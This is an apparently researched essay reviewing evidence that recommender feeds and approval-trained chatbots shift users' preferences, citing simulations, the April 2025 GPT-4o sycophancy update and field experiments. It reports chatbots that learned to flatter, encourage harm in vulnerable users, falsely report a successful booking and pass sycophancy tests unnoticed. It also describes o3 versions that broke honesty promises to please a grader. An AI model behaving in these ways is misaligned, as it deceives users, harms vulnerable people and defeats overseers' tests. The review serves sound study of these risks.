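The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many copies of the program learned in parallel, and at regular intervals copies of the best fifth replaced the worst fifth. Programs in large populations often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more reward later. Selection favoured programs whose earlier choices had left them in a good position, even though no single program was planning ahead.

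Even without the outer loop, Q-learning, a common algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards. During training it mostly repeated its previous choice, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. This made cooperation look better than it was.

The outer loop resembles how companies test versions of a feed and keep the ones with the best metrics. They will tend to keep versions that have made their users easier to please, even if each version predicts only the next click.

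Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below, perhaps because only fairly good predictors can find the strategy of changing readers' interests.

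Researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the programs through different copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender, so designers cannot assume that a method that passes a simple test will also work in a feed.

### Tampering with users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined whether a recommender would find a manipulative strategy by itself. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's preferences. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition refers only to what the system does, so it can apply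 to a system with no intentions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people on social media, though they stress that the rule is greatly simplified.

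They trained the recommender with Q-learning to maximise clicks. With left-wing users it settled on a strategy in three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing articles and so found out what the user liked.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but strengthened the user's left-wing tastes.
- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

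It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not become polarised in this simulation, and it gave them what they already liked. It also used the strategy on users whose starting preferences were not used in training.

The recommender learned to polarise people without any record of their political views. It used only counts of how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked on, along with estimates of the clicks each choice would eventually bring.

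Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always used whichever had the best click rate. It got about as many clicks as the trained one. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a less harmful one would have done nearly as well. But the result also suggests that, in this simulation, the company would lose little by forbidding the manipulative strategy. The comparison is slightly flawed, since the random phase showed users some opposing articles and so must have polarised them a little too.

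### Conditions in real products

A feed can learn to change its users in this way only if its training takes later responses into account, it can change those users, and changing them increases its reward. Outside simulations, the evidence is much better for the first condition than for the other two.

YouTube and Meta have both used reinforcement learning in recommendation, and Carroll and colleagues note that such work has significantly improved real-world performance. So at least some deployed systems have optimized for outcomes beyond the next click. How far beyond is less clear, and a system that plans to the end of a half-hour session has little time to change a user's politics. X's published formula, by contrast, adds up predictions about a user's response to a single post, though the company's experiments may provide a longer horizon.

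The simulations assume that users can be moved far enough, so this is harder to establish. Glickman and Sharot's experiments influenced real people's judgements but did not test their preferences. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Field data are also difficult to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) concerns a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted one category of content. The recommender can learn from users' responses to the boost, so it may keep showing them more of that category after the boost ends. Suppose the platform had underestimated how much Ruth liked cycling. After a week of extra cycling stories, it would correct its estimate and show her more of them, and her clicks would rise although her tastes had not changed. An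 analyst could easily mistake this for an induced preference shift. Researchers can test for this, because the paper's model predicts the largest effects for the users whose tastes the platform had misjudged most.

A platform could plausibly profit from changing its users' tastes. It may have more content for some tastes than for others, people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones, and predictable people are easier to serve. But users who are bored or annoyed during the change may leave, which the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans did not allow. Facebook's two-year clickbait experiment is evidence that the harm from a bad experience can appear late, but it does not show that a company can profit by giving people new tastes.

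Even if all three conditions hold, training still has to find the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to reach the best policy eventually, but large platforms use neural networks, which have no such guarantee. Researchers have found manipulative strategies in chatbots trained on simulated user feedback, but in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

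A company could look for signs of such a strategy in its own logs. In the simulation, the sign was that the recommender repeatedly showed left-wing users right-wing articles they were unlikely to click on. A recommender that is only exploring also shows people items they are unlikely to click on, but it should do so less as it learns what they like, and those items should not consistently make some other kind of content more appealing later.

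## Chatbots trained on user approval

There is only weak evidence that deployed recommenders have learned to change their users. The evidence for chatbots is stronger, because OpenAI has explained how a change in training led ChatGPT to flatter people, and researchers have compared the conversations users rated highly with the ones they later regretted.

### How a rating becomes a behaviour

Developers rarely train a chatbot on user ratings alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score an answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal therefore affects how the chatbot behaves with all its users, including those who never rate anything.

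Suppose Ruth walks out of a family lunch after an argument with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. One possible answer takes her side. Another says that she had reason to be annoyed but should ring her sister. The scores here are made up:

| Answer | Quality score | Chance of a thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes her side | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Suggests a call | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If only quality counts, training favours the call. If the developer adds the chance of a thumbs-up with a weight of w, the totals are:

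takes her side: 0.4 + 0.8w

suggests a call: 0.7 + 0.6w

The first total is higher when w exceeds 1.5. The developer never asked for flattery, and most people in Ruth's position would have given the better answer a thumbs-up too.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot's behaviour. If raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55 of 100 comparisons, a model that predicts their judgements will score that answer a little higher, and a chatbot trained heavily to maximise the score may give the agreeable answer nearly every time.

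*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why people might approve of answers that don't benefit them. People like to hear their own views confirmed. They usually rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so a user's thumbs-up for advice about her sister can't reflect whether the two are still speaking a month later. They also can't see everything a chatbot does, such as a failed attempt to book a ticket. Ratings still contain useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

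### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback and memory, more recent data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing how much each change contributed, so the ratings signal is a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

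Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests on prepared questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it.

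The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check in any case, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users' approval was misleading in training, it was likely to be misleading in the test too.

Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. The company had completed the release by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

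Before release, OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide, but it used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, not on ordinary users seeking reassurance, such as someone who wants to hear that she was right to walk out of lunch. This is a good example of the gap one would expect from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about misuse, though it fits structural risk in the strict sense less well because one company caused the problem and fixed it within days.

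### An earlier laboratory experiment

Williams and colleagues had produced more extreme behaviour in the laboratory the year before. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and used language models to play the users. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

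| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
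| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. At first all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. The researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the notes did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

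Such a small group can matter because the chatbot could tell its users apart. If it can recognise the 2 users in 100 whom the strategy pleases, it can gain their approval and keep that of the other 98, which it would lose if it had to treat everyone alike. The strategy then raises the total reward however small the group is. Paid raters are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

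In the therapy setting, the chatbot only had to find users who would already approve, without changing anyone. The advice setting is closer to Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward model, because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Both strategies could work within two exchanges, so a short planning horizon did not protect against them.

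Adding standard safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer people away from booking. The harmful chatbots often scored much the same as the original model on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users was indistinguishable from the original.

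The experiment used only simulated users, with instructions to reward harmful answers, and the researchers admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. It shows that training on approval can teach a chatbot to identify vulnerable users who reward harmful answers, if such users exist. It can't show how many real users do this, or whether any company's chatbot has learned to identify them.

### When training teaches a model about its grader

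Automated graders now score much of what models produce in training. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its answers would be the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it.

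Two copies of the same model were trained on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second set, these preferences were reversed. If the copy trained on the first set then favors completing the task more than the other copy does, the grader's supposed preference is influencing the model more than the leadership's.

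The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

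These versions had no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that the public used. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the run focused on the model's capabilities rather than on users' approval. The result matters for sycophancy because a model whose behaviour depends on what it predicts a grader will reward may do well on a sycophancy test and still flatter people when nothing suggests it is being tested.

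### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for cases where what users approved of differed from what benefited them. Laboratory experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a conversation log, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to move a person in one of these directions. Another Claude model rated each conversation's potential from none to severe. In a validation sample, more than 95 per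 cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates for severe cases:

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusional belief | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
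| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These are low rates, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first type daily. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The users took an active part. In a typical case of reality distortion, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user built a larger theory on it. In cases of action distortion, users often asked Claude to write a message to a partner or relative and seemed to send it word for word.

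The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But different people may have started to send ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also have become a smaller part of the sample. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude itself became worse.

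In the same sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, for all three types. The pattern reversed when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgements or scripts. These users often expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted, and their ratings were well below average.

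The most likely explanation is that people rate advice before they discover the harm it does them. If so, a developer that trains on these ratings learns when users like a draft message, but learns that they later regretted it only if they return to the same conversation. The comparison is limited because the two groups of ratings come from different conversations, so nobody observed the same people changing their minds. The researchers also used regret as one of the signs of harm, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising.

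False beliefs were an exception, because people who had adopted them and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations above average. A developer could learn about many regretted messages by asking for ratings a month later, but a user who still believes in a conspiracy would presumably rate the conversation as highly as before.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's own training would make disempowering replies more common. A preference model predicts which answers people will prefer, and they used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the model picked the best of up to 32 answers. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the answers it had to choose from. Training on such a model would therefore probably not increase these replies much,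 but it would not remove them either.

### Experiments with sycophantic advice

The Claude ratings do not show whether agreement itself increases approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning people to receive agreeable or critical advice.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which voters had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

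In the main experiment, 800 people in the United States recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the person's actions. In two other experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The table shows the estimated effects of sycophantic advice, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

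| Outcome | Live chat | Imagined disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 and +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 and −1.04 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.46 | +0.64 and +0.90 |
| Likelihood of returning for more advice | +0.61 | +0.83 and +0.96 |

The advice that made people less willing to apologise also got higher ratings, so a reward signal based on those ratings would favour that advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its influence. A neutral, machine-like tone did not significantly change its influence either.

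The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" answers as agreement. The figures therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and the differences might be smaller if the sycophantic adviser were compared with an even-handed one. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions immediately after one session, and did not follow them over time as a month-long trial of ChatGPT use did.

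### Delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined much longer exchanges, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had. Many of the 19 came from a support group. Some believed that they had made great discoveries in physics or that their chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

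A language model labelled the messages using 28 descriptions the researchers had written. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, but that figure is hard to interpret because it includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good therapist also does. More tellingly, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

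Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to write them. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

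The study can't show how common such conversations are or whether chatbots caused the delusions, because it had no comparison group and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. In a check, the automatic labels matched the researchers' majority judgement only 77.9 per cent of the time. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but it is unclear from the logs how much of its behaviour came from training on ratings. The logs do show a belief and a chatbot's support for it growing together over thousands of messages, which an eight-turn experiment could not show.

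### Complaints, tests and current scores

There are good reasons to think that companies will keep sycophancy in check. Many users dislike obvious flattery. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days and thanked the people who had spoken up. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

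Measured sycophancy fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores (lower is better) of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, which are reductions of 64 and 72 per cent. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

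Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude, though it has not disappeared. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A chatbot could score well on a sycophancy test by being too harsh, so developers have to measure both faults.

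The published checks for the newest models are broader, and the following two results do not measure sycophancy. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards included an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Anthropic's standard safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 covered user wellbeing, and results across all the tests were mixed compared with Mythos 5.

Complaints and average scores work best against flattery that everybody sees. They are less likely to reveal a chatbot that behaves well with most people and badly with a few, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. People who are happy with a false belief also have no reason to complain. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy in their participants' chats with GPT-5, but they had too few of these chats to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. To catch such cases, a test would have to include simulated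 users who resemble the vulnerable ones and run long enough to show whether their beliefs escalate.

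## Experiments on whether feeds and chatbots change people

To find out whether months of a chatbot's answers change what its users want, researchers have to follow the users, not just test the answers. They also need a comparison group, because people's preferences change anyway. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, asked 160 people to rate six preferences before and after new experiences they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If those people had also been trying out a chatbot, a researcher with no comparison group could easily have attributed the change to the chatbot.

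An induced preference shift is therefore the difference between two changes:

induced shift = (change with the system) − (change without it)

Suppose the share who would pick a trial story over a council story rises from 40 to 55 per cent among people with Ruth's feed. Among people without it, the share rises from 40 to 50 per cent because the whole city is following one trial. The feed caused 5 points of the 15-point rise.

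This calculation depends on a sound comparison between the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and a measurement at the start shows whether they were. A delay before the final measurement distinguishes a lasting change from the after-effect of the last session. Measuring behaviour also matters, because people may report a change that never affects what they do. Each experiment that has found a change lacks at least one of these features, usually the delay.

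Most feed experiments also measure political attitudes, such as warmth towards a party or approval of a policy. These attitudes mix preferences with beliefs, so a shift in them is only indirect evidence that preferences have changed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the professor who evaluated the collaboration called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the academics' independence.

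Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. Their time on Facebook fell by a fifth. The participants were already heavy users. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, those who kept the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more.

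The chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related experiments altered the feeds in other ways, with similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In another experiment, removing reshared posts lowered participants' knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect polarisation, CSMaP reports. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent and found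 no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

Critics object that the comparison group did not have an ordinary feed. Around the time of the vote, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in this period.

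This affects how to interpret one of Guess and colleagues' results, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the normal feed's was about 59, and undoing the emergency changes' 24 per cent cut raises it to about 78. Facebook's everyday ranking may therefore have reduced untrustworthy content by as little as 22 per cent. The real figure is probably between 22 and 41 per cent, because the emergency changes began partway through the experiment.

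The criticism does less damage to the finding about attitudes. The emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, which should have made an effect easier to detect, but Guess and colleagues still found none. The criticism is a bigger problem for the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, because the feed already contained less untrustworthy content for them to remove. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, adds that they counted as untrustworthy only sources that Meta's checks had repeatedly caught. For COVID vaccines, unflagged misleading material had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers caught.

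### Moving only the hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the position of one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they read. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including animosity towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

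The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts instead. Each experiment had its own randomly assigned comparison group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the week ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each of these shifts with three years or more of change in American society. But the 95 per cent intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), so the true effects could be close to zero.

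Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74 per cent reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X. In questions shown inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while reading, but these differences were no longer significant in the final survey. The change in warmth lasted at least a day longer than the change in mood, and nobody measured it after that.

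The extension had no significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they liked and reposted.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when somebody starts to use an algorithmic feed, which neither Guess and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues did. The test was possible because users of X in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, 76 per cent of whom were on the algorithmic feed, and paid each person to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, picked at random.

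This produced two experiments. Some people on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and some people on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
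| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. About 3,760 people took part in the switching-off comparison and only about 1,200 in the switching-on comparison, so a small sample can't explain why switching off had no significant effects. Neither switch changed party loyalty or warmth towards the parties.

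Gauthier and colleagues found that the asymmetry was probably due to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organisations, and some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts its user follows, so these people would still see the activists' posts if they switched back. The researchers checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched.

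This is the best evidence so far that a deployed feed has changed its users' choices, because following an account is a behavior and not only a self-report. But the people who switched the feed on had earlier opted out of X's default feed, so they may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. Adjusting for measured differences, such as their being older and better educated, did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues could not measure others, such as a desire for control.

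The conservative direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

The best explanation for the Meta results is that the researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for a long time. If Ruth's feed went chronological in December, it would still contain the court reporters she had started to follow in the spring. An experiment that compared her with readers who kept the algorithm would find little difference, even if the algorithm had changed her that year, because both groups would have spent the year using it.

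The experiment on X supports this explanation, because switching the algorithm off did nothing there either. But nobody has published the matching test on Facebook, where almost everyone has had an algorithmic feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also lost the accounts they followed. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump, net of votes for his opponent, but this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

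Facebook users also saw less politics than Piccardi and colleagues' participants did. Links to political news made up 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw on Facebook, according to Iyer, whereas 32 per cent of the posts the participants saw concerned politics or social issues. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the 32 per cent figure covers a wider range of content and comes from a study that excluded people with hardly any political content in their feeds.

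Facebook's chronological feed may also have had effects that cancelled out. It increased untrustworthy content and reduced uncivil content, which could push attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this by moving only the posts most likely to cause hostility. That may also be why they found a change in warmth towards the other party when Gauthier and colleagues did not. Piccardi's browser extension cut people's exposure to such posts by 91 per cent, probably a much bigger change than the difference between X's two feeds.

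All these experiments could understate the total effect of ranking, because participants' friends kept their normal feeds and continued to share what they saw there. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook experiment also could not measure how ranking affects what people choose to post.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

The clearest evidence of a shift in preferences comes from chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. About a third, chosen at random, got a daily prompt on a personal topic, such as what they were grateful for. Others got prompts on non-personal topics, and the rest could talk about anything.

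Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick several options, including a chatbot and a person, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Conversation topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
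| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People could tick both, so they could add a chatbot without unticking human company. The fall in the last column is therefore a separate finding, not an automatic result of the rise in AI.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the changes seen in every group could partly reflect the time of year or something in the news. Compared with the non-personal group, which is the next best comparison, personal conversations raised the share who would choose AI by 12.8 points and lowered the share who would choose a person by 8.8. Open-ended conversations raised the share who would choose AI by 10.7 points and lowered the share who would choose a person by 3.9, though the 3.9-point drop was not statistically significant.

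The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use. Emotional support was the main topic of 9.6 per cent of its conversations, compared with 43.1 per cent in the personal group, yet its members' preference for AI rose almost as much. People can apparently start to see a chatbot as a confidant even if they mostly use it for other things.

The results call for caution because the groups differed before the trial began. At that point, 31.6 per cent of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between random groups of about 330 people, but dropout might have. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained after many had left and the researchers had excluded those who missed too many tasks. If people who disliked discussing their private lives with a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group,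 those who stayed would have been more open to AI from the start, and perhaps more likely to warm to it.

After Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, the odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. The adjustment accounts for the gap at the start, but not for people who left because the conversations were putting them off.

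Participants were more likely to prefer AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings, or if they had often shared problems with it. These are correlations, since nobody randomly varied how much the chatbot validated people. Those who were already growing to like the chatbot may have told it more and so received more validation.

### What a five-minute conversation changes

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other and told them which. After five minutes of texting, participants chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger next time.

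After talking to an AI for five minutes, 70.1 per cent of people chose AI for the next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

However, the group sizes they report allow a comparison with what the same people had chosen beforehand:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time |
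| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the difference comes from people whose preference shifted towards human company after they talked to a stranger. The preferences of those who talked to an AI hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and no group went without a conversation, but it suggests that a short talk with a person can shift this preference at least as much as a short talk with a machine.

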